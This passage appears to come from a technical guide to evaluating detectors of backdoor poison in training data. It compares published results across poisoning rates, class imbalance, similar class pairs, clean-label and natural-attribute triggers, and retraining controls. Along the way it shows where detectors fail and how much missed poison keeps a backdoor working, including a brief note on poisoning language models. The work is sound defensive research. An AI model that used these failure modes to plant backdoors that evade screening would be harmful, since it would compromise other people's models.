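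Huang and colleagues keep k = 16 as the default because they consider such high poisoning rates unrealistic for web data. They cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset would cost an attacker $10, while poisoning 0.1% would cost $10,000. This argument is fair for web data but wouldn't apply to a small dataset from a single supplier. They also found that performance was stable for k between 16 and 256 at lower rates, so 256 looks like the safer choice for a defender who doesn't know how much poison to expect.

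### Weak at both ends

Pan and colleagues compared seven earlier detectors, including spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering, across 56 attack settings. They report that these detectors do poorly when the poisoning rate is very low or very high, such as 0.05% or 20%, and they judge none of them robust to changes in the rate. They had some interest in finding this because they were introducing a competing detector, but it agrees with the results above. The problem arises partly because spectral signatures and SPECTRE need the defender to guess the rate.

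ASSET, their own detector, had the same trouble at first. It trains a network to have both a low loss on a small set of trusted clean samples and a high loss on the whole suspect dataset. The two aims roughly cancel out for clean samples, so only the poisoned ones should end up with a high loss. But when there is very little poison, nearly all of the pressure towards a high loss falls on clean samples. This outweighs the pressure towards a low loss, so clean and poisoned samples both end up with high losses.

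Pan and colleagues fixed this by adding an inner step that picks out the most suspicious samples. The network then raises the loss on only those samples. Far fewer of them are clean, so the clean samples keep their low losses.

### Unequal classes

The standard image collections have classes of equal or nearly equal size, but real datasets often don't. *RPP* tests detectors on data where one class is much larger than the others. The evaluators kept one class of MNIST at full size, cut the other nine to the same smaller size, and ran a BadNets attack that relabelled images from the small classes as the large one. Each entry again gives sensitivity followed by the false positive rate.

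| Largest class / smallest class | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100% / 56.8% |
| 100 | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100% / 84.3% |
| 200 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

Activation clustering flags fewer images as the classes become more unequal, so its sensitivity falls while its specificity improves. SCALE-UP flags more images as the imbalance grows, up to a ratio of 100, where its sensitivity is 100% but it also flags 84% of the clean images. At the same ratio, ASSET does worse than random flagging because it flags a larger share of clean images than of poisoned ones. At a ratio of 200, all three flag almost nothing.

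*RPP* attributes the decline to detectors that rely on statistics of a whole class or dataset. The largest class dominates these statistics, and the small classes have too few images for reliable estimates.

The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10. Over ten attacks, the average sensitivity of spectral signatures was 65% with equal classes, 43% at a ratio of 2 and 24% at a ratio of 100. For activation clustering, the figures were 66%, 37% and 15%. Both methods lost more than 20 points at a ratio of 2, which is mild by the standards of real data. Confusion Training, which uses deliberately mislabelled clean samples to stop a network from learning anything except the backdoor, fell from 75% at a ratio of 2 to 4% at 100.

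*RPP* introduces a detector that scores each image separately, which should make it less sensitive to class sizes. Even so, as the ratio rose from 2 to 100, its average sensitivity fell from 91% to 71% and its average false positive rate rose from 11% to 13%. Its average sensitivity at a ratio of 100 was still higher than that of all twelve competitors. The detector also has to reset its cut-off for each dataset. The cut-off was about 0.5 with equal classes and about 0.001 at a ratio of 200. Since the detector flags images that score below the cut-off, a defender who used 0.5 on the second dataset would flag many more clean images.

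An evaluator who tries to vary only the class ratio may also change the poisoning rate and the strength of the backdoor. Eighteen poisoned images are 0.03% of the full MNIST training set but about 0.3% of the version with a class ratio of 200, which has only around 6,200 images. *RPP* also found that the same number of poisoned images produces a stronger backdoor when the classes are more unequal.

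### Measuring the scores over a grid

Medical researchers call a similar problem the spectrum effect. A test's sensitivity can differ between clinics because advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease, and its specificity can differ because some healthy patients have other conditions that resemble the disease. There is also some evidence that prevalence itself affects the scores. However, each clinic normally uses the same test, whereas a poison detector is partly rebuilt from each dataset, so there is more reason to expect its scores to change.

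An evaluator should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity under several conditions before using Bayes' theorem to calculate precision.

1. Choose a range of poisoning rates that covers both ends. For CIFAR-10, this could be 25, 50, 250, 500, 2,500 and 10,000 poisoned images, or 0.05% to 20% of the dataset. With the largest number, poison outnumbers clean images in the target class.
2. Choose several class ratios, such as 1, 2, 10 and 100. Make the target class the largest in some tests and the smallest in others. Hold the number of poisoned images constant in one set of tests and their share constant in another.
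3. For every combination, plant the poison, train the network again and run the detector with the same settings, since a defender couldn't adjust them to each case.
4. Check whether the backdoor works in each case. With very little poison it may not, and low sensitivity then means something different.
5. Record the four counts for the whole dataset and for the target class.
6. Calculate precision from the sensitivity and false positive rate measured under the conditions closest to the ones the defender expects. If the defender doesn't know what to expect, report the worst case as well.

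The last step can change the answer considerably. Suppose 1% of a dataset is poisoned and its largest class is 100 times the size of its smallest. Activation clustering's MNIST scores at a ratio of 2 would give a precision of 6%, while its scores at a ratio of 100 give 28%. At 100, the detector misses more of the poison than it does at 2, but the images it flags are much more likely to be poisoned. For ASSET, using the scores at 100 instead of those at 2 lowers the precision from 2% to 0.6%, so at 100 an image it flags is less likely than average to be poisoned.

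A full grid of six poisoning rates, four class ratios and three runs of each would require 72 trained networks for every attack. That is manageable for CIFAR-10, but Huang and colleagues needed about 100 GPU-hours to train each of their CLIP models, so the same grid would take 7,200 GPU-hours. For a large model, an evaluator might test only the highest and lowest plausible rates and two or three in between. Using only two rates is risky because testing LID at just 0.01% and 0.1%, for example, would have missed the reversal.

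## Testing on classes that look alike

The choice of source and target class can change a detector's scores as much as the amount of poison does. In one experiment, activation clustering caught 94% of the poisoned images when the attacker relabelled cars as dogs, but only 47% when the relabelled images were cats. The rest of the experiment only partly supports the obvious explanation, which is that cats look more like dogs than cars do.

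### Nine class pairs

Chen and colleagues had tested activation clustering on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, with accuracies close to 100%. In 2019, when the method was a year old, Chan and Ong tried it on CIFAR-10, where some classes are much more alike. They reused eight class pairs from Tran and colleagues' work on spectral signatures and added a cat-and-dog pair as another case of very similar classes.

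For each pair, they relabelled 500 images and trained a ResNet18, a common image-classification network. They did this once with each of two triggers. One was a photograph from another dataset, laid over the image at 20% opacity, and the other was a single pixel with a random position and colour. They compared activation clustering with their own method on the resulting 18 tests.

The method looks for the trigger in the network's input gradients, which measure the loss's sensitivity to each pixel. The network labels a patterned cat "dog" only if the neurons that respond to the trigger outweigh all those that respond to features of cats, so the trigger neurons need large weights. A pixel's gradient depends on the weights of the active neurons, so a patterned cat should have large gradients where the trigger is, while a real dog should not, because it doesn't activate the trigger neurons. The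 gradients of a single image are too noisy to show this, so the method combines all the images in a class.

1. Train a network on the suspect data. Calculate each image's input gradient using the loss for its given label, and scale all the gradients to the same length.
2. Within each class, find the direction in which the gradients are strongest overall (the leading eigenvector from the previous section). Record each gradient's component along it, which gives one number per image.
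3. Fit two bell curves to the numbers in each class. A clean class should give two nearly identical groups, and a poisoned class two distinct ones. The class whose groups are farthest apart is the suspected target.
4. Recalculate the gradients of the suspicious images using the loss for every other label in turn. The label that gives the largest average component is the suspected source class. If the images are patterned cats, the trigger is what makes the network choose "dog" over "cat", so it dominates the gradient when the loss refers to "cat".
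5. Recalculate the gradients of the whole target class using the source label, divide the images into two groups again, and flag the smaller group.

Steps 3 and 4 identified the correct classes in all 18 tests. When cats with the overlay were relabelled as dogs, the distance between the two groups was 0.0427 in the dog class and at most 0.0032 in any other. The margin was much narrower for trucks relabelled as birds, where the distance in the bird class was only 1.6 times the distance in the truck class. Using the source label instead of the target label in step 5 raised average sensitivity from 77.5% to 93.0% over the nine overlay tests.

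Chan and Ong number the pairs in their comparison but don't name them. The names in the table below are inferred from the paper's appendix, which lists the gradient method's scores with class names, in an order that matches the numbered scores row for row. Each entry gives specificity, then sensitivity, in per cent.

| Class pair | Overlay: clustering | Overlay: gradients | Pixel: clustering | Pixel: gradients |
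|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat to dog | 70.7 / 46.6 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 71.7 / 80.0 | 99.6 / 92.8 |
| Ship to frog | 73.4 / 96.2 | 99.6 / 96.0 | 65.3 / 92.0 | 99.5 / 88.6 |
| Car to cat | 99.8 / 93.4 | 99.2 / 95.6 | 99.4 / 97.4 | 99.7 / 99.0 |
| Airplane to bird | 50.6 / 13.0 | 99.7 / 89.8 | 53.4 / 25.4 | 96.8 / 84.4 |
| Horse to deer | 72.4 / 70.8 | 97.5 / 87.4 | 85.8 / 92.4 | 99.9 / 99.0 |
| Truck to bird | 68.4 / 79.8 | 99.5 / 95.4 | 59.7 / 44.6 | 99.7 / 100 |
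| Cat to horse | 59.2 / 6.4 | 98.9 / 95.8 | 72.3 / 97.2 | 99.1 / 95.8 |
| Dog to cat | 50.0 / 45.2 | 99.7 / 89.2 | 64.9 / 59.0 | 99.3 / 94.0 |
| Car to dog | 99.8 / 94.2 | 99.6 / 93.6 | 99.7 / 91.0 | 99.5 / 99.8 |

These specificities appear to cover only the target class. Activation clustering splits every class into two clusters, so its specificity could hardly have reached 99.8% if the smaller cluster in each of the other nine classes had counted as flagged.

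The target class holds 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, which is enough to calculate precision. For cat to dog with the overlay, activation clustering flagged 1,698 images, of which 233 were poisoned, a precision of 14%. The gradient method flagged about 503, of which 473 were poisoned, a precision of 94%. For airplane to bird, clustering flagged 2,535 images, of which only 65 were poisoned. That precision of 2.6% is well below the 9.1% expected from flagging images at random. For car to cat, clustering's precision was 98%.

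With the overlay, activation clustering's sensitivity averaged 61% over the nine pairs, but it caught 94% of the poison from one pair and 6% from another. A defender who read only the average would not know that sensitivity varied this much.

### Does similarity explain the failures?

Chan and Ong speculate that it does. CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and dogs look more alike than different digits or traffic signs do, so the activations of a patterned cat may closely resemble those of a real dog.

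Chen and colleagues expected the activations of poisoned images to stay near the source class, because the network still has to distinguish that class from the target. But the network also labels the patterned cats "dog", so its last hidden layer must represent them differently from ordinary cats. High accuracy on ordinary cats and dogs doesn't show how close the patterned cats' activations are to those of the dogs.

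The best evidence for the similarity explanation comes from pairs with the same target class. When the trigger was the overlay and the target was dog, clustering caught 94.2% of the poisoned cars but only 46.6% of the poisoned cats. When the target was cat, it caught 93.4% of the cars and 45.2% of the dogs. The target class and the number of poisoned images are the same within each comparison, so the source class is the most likely explanation for the difference. The comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, however, because the pixel's colour and position changed from pair to pair, and the overlaid photograph apparently did too.

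Class similarity explains other results less well. With the pixel trigger, clustering caught 92.4% of the poison for horse to deer but only 44.6% for truck to bird, even though most people would consider horses and deer the more similar pair. For cat to horse, sensitivity was 6.4% with the overlay and 97.2% with the pixel, although the two classes are equally similar in both tests.

The strength of the backdoor may explain some of this. In the overlay tests, clustering had its lowest sensitivities on cat to horse and airplane to bird, which also had the weakest backdoors. The networks still classified 16.6% and 16.5% of the triggered test images correctly. But the cat-to-dog backdoor was strong, with only 4.6% of triggered images classified correctly, and clustering missed more than half the poison. With the pixel trigger, clustering again had its lowest sensitivity on airplane to bird, even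 though that network classified only 1.0% of triggered images correctly.

Chan and Ong never measured how similar the classes were, so it is easy to find a resemblance afterwards for whichever pair did badly. Airplanes and birds both appear against the sky, for example, but ships and frogs both appear near water, and clustering caught 96.2% of the poison for that pair. Chan and Ong also report only one result for each test, with no range over repeated training runs.

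### When the detector picks the wrong cluster

In four of the 18 tests, activation clustering's sensitivity was lower than its false positive rate. In the airplane-to-bird test with the overlay, it flagged 13.0% of the poisoned images and 49.4% of the clean ones. Flagging at random would make the two rates about equal, so a large gap in this direction suggests that the clusters partly separated poisoned images from clean ones but that the detector flagged the wrong cluster.

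The published percentages are enough to reconstruct both clusters for cat to horse.

| Trigger | Cluster | Patterned cats | Real horses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | Smaller (flagged) | 32 | 2,040 | 2,072 |
| Overlay | Larger | 468 | 2,960 | 3,428 |
| Pixel | Smaller (flagged) | 486 | 1,385 | 1,871 |
| Pixel | Larger | 14 | 3,615 | 3,629 |

With each trigger, k-means put more than 93% of the patterned cats in one cluster. That cluster happened to be the larger one with the overlay and the smaller one with the pixel. The difference between 6.4% and 97.2% therefore comes mostly from the rule that the smaller cluster is poison, rather than from how well the activations separated.

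The patterned cats and the real horses separated poorly in both tests, since every cluster was mostly horses. In the seven overlay tests where clustering had low specificity, it flagged between 27% and 50% of the clean images, which resembles how k-means splits a clean class. K-means probably divided the real horses by some natural difference, such as colour or background, and put most of the patterned cats in the same cluster.

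The 96.2% sensitivity for ship to frog needs the same caution, because the flagged cluster held 1,330 real frogs along with the 481 poisoned ships. Clustering cleanly separated the poisoned images from the rest only when the source class was cars.

Flagging the other cluster wouldn't fix the cat-to-horse result. With the overlay, it would raise sensitivity to 93.6%, but the defender would lose 2,960 of the 5,000 real horse images, and precision would be only 14%.

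The retraining rule that Chen and colleagues preferred would have avoided these losses but missed the poison. Suppose the network trained without the cluster classified every image in it by its true content. In the larger overlay cluster, 2,960 images would keep the label "horse" and 468 would become "cat", so the rule would clear that cluster, and it would clear the smaller one too. By the same calculation, it would clear both clusters for every overlay pair except the two with cars. The detector would therefore have flagged nothing in seven of the nine tests, giving a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0% in those seven.

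An evaluator can catch this problem by counting the poisoned and clean images in each cluster. If most of the poison is in one cluster with few clean images, the clustering worked, and a better rule for choosing between clusters could help. If both clusters are mostly clean, no choice between them will give a useful detector.

### Poison from the target class itself

In clean-label attacks, the poisoned images belong to the target class, so the detector can distinguish them from clean images of that class only by the attacker's alteration. The gradient method would have no source class to find in step 4. Chan and Ong tested it only on relabelled images.

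Clean-label poison is harder to detect than dirty-label poison for some detectors but not others. The average sensitivities below come from Yang and colleagues' tests of eight dirty-label and four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 97% | 28% |
| AGPD | 94% | 25% |
| SPECTRE | 87% | 84% |
| Beatrix | 74% | 96% |
| Confusion Training | 72% | 98% |
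| SCR | 99.6% | 100% |

PSBD and AGPD did well on the dirty-label attacks but missed most of the clean-label poison. Confusion Training and Beatrix, which compares correlations among an image's activations with those of trusted images, both scored more than 20 points higher on the clean-label poison. Four attacks are too few to establish a general pattern, but the table does show that a detector's results on dirty-label attacks are a poor guide to its results on clean-label poison.

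Results can also differ between clean-label attacks. Han and colleagues cleaned datasets with activation clustering and retrained the models. Three of the attacks were versions of Wicked Oddities, which chooses the target-class images that will make the backdoor most effective. After cleaning, their triggers still worked on 89% to 94% of test images, about as often as without a defence, so activation clustering had left enough poison in the data to install the backdoor. The same procedure reduced the success rate of a fourth attack, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%.

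That last result is hard to reconcile with *RPP*, where activation clustering detected only 9.3% of the Narcissus poison. The two papers may have used different settings for the attack or the detector. The name of the attack alone is not enough for a reader to predict what another evaluator would find.

Clean-label poison can also make a detector flag the clean images around it. Zhao and Wressnegger used a clean-label attack to poison half of the target class in CIFAR-10. With a ResNet18, their detector caught 99.9% of the poison, but 39% of the images it flagged (about 1,600) were clean.

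### Triggers made of natural attributes

In an attack called BAAT, the trigger is an attribute of the picture's own content rather than a pattern stamped onto it, and its exact appearance varies between images. Yang and colleagues used it as a clean-label attack on three datasets. The entries again give specificity followed by sensitivity, in per cent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
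|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 73.6 / 0.2 | 98.4 / 0.0 | 97.2 / 0.4 |
| FLARE | 79.7 / 0.0 | 99.0 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 |
| AGPD | 96.7 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.0 | 63.1 / 96.8 |
| Beatrix | 94.9 / 89.6 | 96.2 / 94.0 | 94.8 / 0.0 |
| Confusion Training | 95.1 / 100 | 98.2 / 98.0 | 98.3 / 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 / 97.0 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 40.4 |
| SCR | 97.6 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 99.7 / 100 |

On CIFAR-10, PSBD flagged about 13,000 clean images and one of the 500 poisoned ones. FLARE, which splits the data into two clusters and flags the more stable one, flagged about 10,000 clean images and no poisoned ones. Random flagging at those rates would have caught about 130 and 100 poisoned images, respectively. FLARE seems to have flagged the wrong cluster again. PSBD doesn't use clusters, but its score must have made the poisoned images look more normal than many clean ones.

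Something other than the natural trigger may explain the low detection rates. PSBD also caught only 2.6% of the poisoned images from SIG, a clean-label attack whose trigger is an artificial wave pattern. The drop to 0% for Beatrix and Confusion Training on Tiny ImageNet is also hard to interpret, because BAAT poisoned half of the target class there but only a tenth in the other two datasets. To isolate the effect of a natural trigger, an evaluator would have to compare it with an artificial one on the same images, at the same poisoning rate and with an equally strong backdoor.

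### Unusual clean images

Clean images can also resemble poisoned ones. A class of dogs might include a few wearing coats or standing in snow, and a detector that looks for outliers may flag them. These false alarms can be concentrated in one kind of image, so deleting the flagged images could remove nearly every dog in snow.

SCR, the detector from Yang and colleagues, uses its trusted clean images to account for such differences before it looks for poison.

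1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its internal features for every inspected and trusted image.
2. Approximate each inspected image's features, h, by a weighted average of the features of trusted images with the same label. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and minimise the squared distance between h and the average, plus a small penalty on large weights. A white dog in snow might be mostly a blend of a trusted white dog and a trusted dog in snow.
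3. Subtract the blend from h. The remainder, called the residual, is whatever the trusted images could not reproduce.
4. In each class, model the residuals as a mixture of two groups, one centred on zero and the other on a shift u. Poisoned images should share a shift because they share a trigger, whereas unusual clean images should differ from the blend in various ways.
5. Compare the size of the shift across classes. A class goes on to the next step only if its shift exceeds the median by more than 10 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the classes usually differ.
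6. In those classes, score each image by the component of its residual along u. Flag scores more than about 2.5 standard deviations above the average for trusted images, each of which the method scores without using that image in its own blend.

In the BAAT test on CIFAR-10, poisoned and clean images overlapped in the original features but separated more clearly in the residuals. Only the attacked class passed step 5.

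Yang and colleagues also tested the method with one part changed. Each entry below gives the average specificity and then the average sensitivity over all the attacks on a dataset.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.0 / 99.7 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 99.8 / 99.8 |
| Subtract the average trusted image | 99.4 / 90.5 | 100 / 77.5 | 100 / 44.4 |
| Subtract the nearest trusted image | 99.8 / 18.1 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 |
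| Subtract the average of the five nearest | 99.6 / 80.1 | 100 / 88.4 | 100 / 65.6 |
| Score by size of residual, ignoring direction | 99.3 / 70.2 | 100 / 16.0 | 100 / 25.5 |
| Skip the class screening | 52.9 / 99.8 | 43.8 / 99.9 | 37.0 / 99.8 |

The blend matters most on Tiny ImageNet, where subtracting the class average instead lowers sensitivity to 44.4%. Sensitivity is averaged over nine attacks, and 44.4% is about four ninths, so the simpler version may have caught nearly everything in four attacks and nothing in the other five because the poisoned class failed the screening.

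A residual's direction matters as well as its size. An unusual dog image can have a large residual, but that residual is less likely to point in the same direction as those of hundreds of other images. Clean classes can also have shared shifts, though, and SCR avoids flagging them mainly by requiring one class to stand out from the rest.

That requirement depends on there being only one target class. If an attacker poisoned six of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the median shift would come from poisoned classes, and those classes would no longer stand out. Yang and colleagues state this assumption and leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

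The trusted images must also cover the natural variety of the class. If none of the trusted dog images shows a dog in snow, the method can't subtract the snow from the residual. Detection got worse with very few trusted images per class, and sensitivity mostly stopped improving at about 30 per class.

SAGE, the detector from Han and colleagues, shows the importance of coverage more directly. It compares each image with a small set of examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. The comparison takes place in the feature space of a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has never seen the poisoned data. An image's score is a weighted share of verified poison:

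score = Σ exp(τ × similarity to j) × gⱼ / Σ exp(τ × similarity to j)

The sums run over the verified examples j, and gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. The constant τ controls how much the nearest examples dominate. SAGE flags scores of 0.5 or more.

The default set for CIFAR-10 has 20 clean examples, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09. To score 0.5, an image must be similar enough to the two poisoned examples to outweigh all 20 clean ones.

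Han and colleagues compared this balanced set with one whose clean examples they drew at random, so that some classes could have few or none. SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images with the balanced set and about 1,500 to 2,200 with the random one. The paper's main results for the same three attacks imply 347 to 506 for the balanced set, but the difference from the random set is still large. SAGE also needed about five verified poisons to find most of the rest with the random set, but only two with the balanced set. A plausible reason is that if none of the set's clean examples are trucks, a clean truck has little resemblance to any of them.

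SAGE relies on poisoned images resembling one another. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make them more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. They did not test this. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, even though they had not been varied to evade it.

### Backdoors that are also features

These detectors can fail when poison looks natural or when clean images look odd. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

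Many detectors borrow from robust statistics, where most of the data come from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. The guarantees in that field depend on knowing something about the distribution, such as that it is roughly a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of how photographs of dogs are distributed.

To illustrate this, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels alone. The trained network then tended to classify other images as cats when hats were added to them. By the usual definition, the cats in hats are clean-label poison. But a dataset could also contain cats in hats because people like to photograph them.

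Suppose two identical datasets each contain the same 100 images of cats in hats. An attacker planted the images in the first dataset, while ordinary photographers supplied them in the second. A detector that sees only the data must flag the same images in both. If it flags 90 of the 100, its sensitivity is 90% in the first dataset, and its false positive rate on those images is 90% in the second. No improvement to the algorithm can raise the sensitivity without also raising the false positive rate.

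An attacker may not need to poison the training data, because ordinary features of a class can already work as triggers. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to another picture can make a network classify the picture as a tennis ball. They cite a similar result for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to images makes a network more likely to classify them as deer. In these cases, the training set contains no poisoned samples for a detector to find.

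The argument is strongest for clean-label poison. With dirty-label poison, the label itself is wrong, so a detector that flags a cat labelled "dog" has found a real error even if no attacker caused it. Trusted images also provide information that the suspect data lack, but using them assumes that they cover the natural features of the class.

Khaddaj and colleagues group the assumptions behind existing defences into four kinds.

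| Assumption | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images separate inside the network | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | The attacker designs poison to blend in with clean activations |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | Methods that search for a small pattern | The trigger is a large natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones | Methods that look for groups of examples that don't help each other | Clean-label poison can still teach the network about its class |
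| Common features are enough to classify clean data well | Methods that guarantee a limited effect from a few poisoned images | Rare features matter for accuracy, as they often do in real data |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any property an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. The network's output on an image measures how strongly it favours the image's given label. Let g(k) be the average output on images with the feature when exactly k training images have it. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more example. Adding a picture of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve the network's accuracy on that breed, while adding one more picture with grass in it changes very little.

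The definition is measurable, but measuring it takes a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data to estimate the square's strength. Their practical detector uses an approximation that takes less computation.

This assumption is appealing because an attacker can't easily break it without weakening the attack. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defender has no reason to worry more about the planted trigger. The drawback for scoring is that even a clean dataset has a strongest feature. A detector that flags the cats in hats in an unpoisoned dataset has found something an attacker could exploit, but all its flags count as false positives.

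An evaluator should therefore decide before the test how to count samples whose natural features work as triggers. Counting them as clean fits the definition of a poisoned sample, and the evaluator can report their flag rate separately, as for cover samples.

### Choosing class pairs and reporting them

To test whether similarity between classes affects a detector, an evaluator needs to measure that similarity without using the detector's results. One way is to train a network on clean data and count its mistakes. If it labels 60 of 1,000 test cats "dog" and only one "ship", cat to dog is a near pair and cat to ship is a far one. This ranks near pairs well, but an accurate network makes too few mistakes on most other pairs to rank them. The evaluator can also measure the distance between two classes' average features, divided by the typical spread within a class. The features should come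 from a network trained on different data, as SAGE's do, so that the poison can't affect them.

1. Publish the similarity measure and its value for every class pair before running the detector. CIFAR-10 has 90 pairs, counting cat to dog and dog to cat separately.
2. For each target class, choose the most similar and least similar source class. This gives 20 pairs for CIFAR-10 and keeps the target the same within each comparison.
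3. Use the same triggers and the same number of poisoned images for all pairs. With two triggers and three training runs of each, the test requires 120 networks.
4. Measure the strength of every backdoor. If near pairs also have weaker backdoors, a difference in sensitivity may have little to do with similarity.
5. Record the four counts within the target class. If the detector uses clusters, record the contents of both.
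6. Add at least one clean-label attack and one natural trigger, since no choice of class pair covers them.
7. Report every pair, the averages for near and far pairs, and the worst pair. Repeat the worst one with new training runs, because the lowest of 20 results is probably low partly by chance.

Unusual clean images should have their own row in the results. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 dogs wear coats, and a detector flags 120 of those and no other clean images. Its specificity is 97.6% within the dog class and 99.8% over the whole dataset, but only 40% for dogs in coats.

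## What the errors do to the trained model

In the running example, the detector catches 450 of the 500 patterned cats and wrongly flags 150 dogs. If a defender deletes all 600 flagged images, the training data still contain 50 patterned cats. Sensitivity and specificity don't show whether those 50 are enough to install the backdoor in the next network, or whether losing the 150 dogs makes that network worse at recognising dogs. To find out, an evaluator has to train the network and test it.

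### Retraining and its controls

1. Delete the flagged samples and train a new network from scratch on the rest. Further training of the backdoored network would test a repair method as well as the filter.
2. Measure the new network's clean accuracy, its clean accuracy on the target class alone, and the attack success rate. The target class often loses the most clean images, but in CIFAR-10 a 10-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 1 point.
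3. Train a network with nothing removed. If the attack fails here, a low success rate after filtering says nothing about the filter.
4. Train a network after removing the same number of samples at random, to show how much of the change comes from having less data.
5. Train a network after removing exactly the planted samples. This perfect removal shows what a filter with no errors would achieve.
6. Repeat each training run a few times, since accuracy varies from run to run.

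*TraceGuard* (2026) proposes a filter for multimodal data and tests the effect of the poison it misses. One control deletes only the poisoned samples that the filter caught and keeps every clean sample, so any remaining attack success comes from the missed poison. The filter caught most of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack success rate was still 78.98% under this control, compared with 1.55% after perfect removal. Performance on the clean task was nearly the same in both cases. Another control deletes clean samples at random to measure the effect of a smaller dataset by itself.

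The network in these tests should resemble the one the defender plans to use. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) filtered poisoned versions of ImageNet with their Confusion Training method, using a small ResNet18, and then trained a much larger ViT-B/16 on the remaining data. The attack success rate was 0% for all three attacks, and accuracy was within 0.1 points of the result without poison.

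### SCR after retraining

Yang and colleagues ran most of these controls for SCR. Each entry below gives, as percentages, overall accuracy, target-class accuracy and attack success rate, averaged over the attacks on that dataset.

| Removed before training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 94.58 / 92.55 / 93.56 | 74.34 / 74.78 / 66.52 | 62.87 / 67.56 / 59.59 |
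| All planted poison | 94.87 / 95.26 / 1.11 | 74.62 / 89.89 / 0.20 | 62.98 / 88.22 / 1.12 |
| Samples flagged by SCR | 94.61 / 92.95 / 0.54 | 74.75 / 86.33 / 0.08 | 63.11 / 85.78 / 0.12 |
| Nothing (data never poisoned) | 94.97 / 92.80 / – | 74.54 / 87.00 / – | 62.96 / 82.00 / – |

SCR stopped the attacks. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any row, so anyone checking only that number would have missed both the working backdoors in the first row and the damage to the target class.

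A network trained after SCR's filtering has target-class accuracy 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than one trained after perfect removal. On CIFAR-10, SCR wrongly flagged an average of about 950 clean images, nearly a fifth of the target class if all of them were in that class. Perfect removal is the fairer comparison because it differs from SCR only by SCR's errors. Yang and colleagues point out that SCR also matches or nearly matches the target-class accuracy of a network trained on the original data.

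The original-data row is also noisy. Tiny ImageNet has 50 labelled test images per class, so 82.00% means 41 correct out of 50, and three more correct answers would have raised it to 88%.

Attack success is lower after SCR than after perfect removal, even though perfect removal leaves no poison. This may be a side effect of SCR's false alarms, which remove real examples of the target class. Even a clean network sometimes misclassifies a triggered image as the target class, and a network trained on fewer real examples of that class will probably choose it less often, including by mistake.

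The random control in the table removes as many samples from each class as SCR did, which is a stricter test than removing samples from the whole dataset. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-100, about 2,500 poisoned images were added to a class of about 500 clean ones. SCR flagged roughly 2,485 of the poisoned images and 247 clean ones. If all the flagged images were in the target class, randomly removing the same number from that class would have left about 45 clean images and 223 poisoned ones. This helps explain why random removal damaged the target class so much while the attacks still worked.

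### When a clean network makes the same mistake

A clean network confuses some pairs of classes more often than others. For example, it is more likely to label a cat "dog" than to label a ship "frog". Chan and Ong compared attack success after their own defence and after spectral signatures, using the single-pixel trigger. After spectral signatures, attack success was 7.2% for cat to dog and 6.7% for dog to cat, but no more than 1.7% for any other pair. The two higher rates may reflect ordinary confusion between cats and dogs rather than a remaining backdoor. To check, an evaluator can put the trigger on test images and run them through a network trained on clean data, as Tran and colleagues did for each of their attacks.

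### Counting the poison left behind

A filter with 95% sensitivity misses 25 of 500 poisoned images, but 250 of 5,000. The number missed matters more than the percentage caught, because the network needs enough poisoned examples to learn a backdoor. For language models, Souly and colleagues found that the number needed barely changed with the amount of clean data. If an attack fails whenever at most m poisoned samples remain, and the attacker planted P, the filter needs a sensitivity of at least 1 − m/P to stop it.

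An evaluator can find m by plotting attack success against the number of poisoned samples. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) plots this for the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, where about 75 poisoned images were enough to create a very effective backdoor. A filter must therefore leave fewer than 75 poisoned images, which requires a sensitivity above 85% if the attacker planted 500 and above 98.5% if the attacker planted 5,000.

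Fewer than 75 poisoned images may also be enough for a backdoor, so these requirements are minimums. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of the training data with a BadNets trigger and deleted a random part of the poison before retraining. Deleting 80% of it, which leaves 100 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, did not remove the backdoor. They saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data, where deleting 80% leaves 20 poisoned images.

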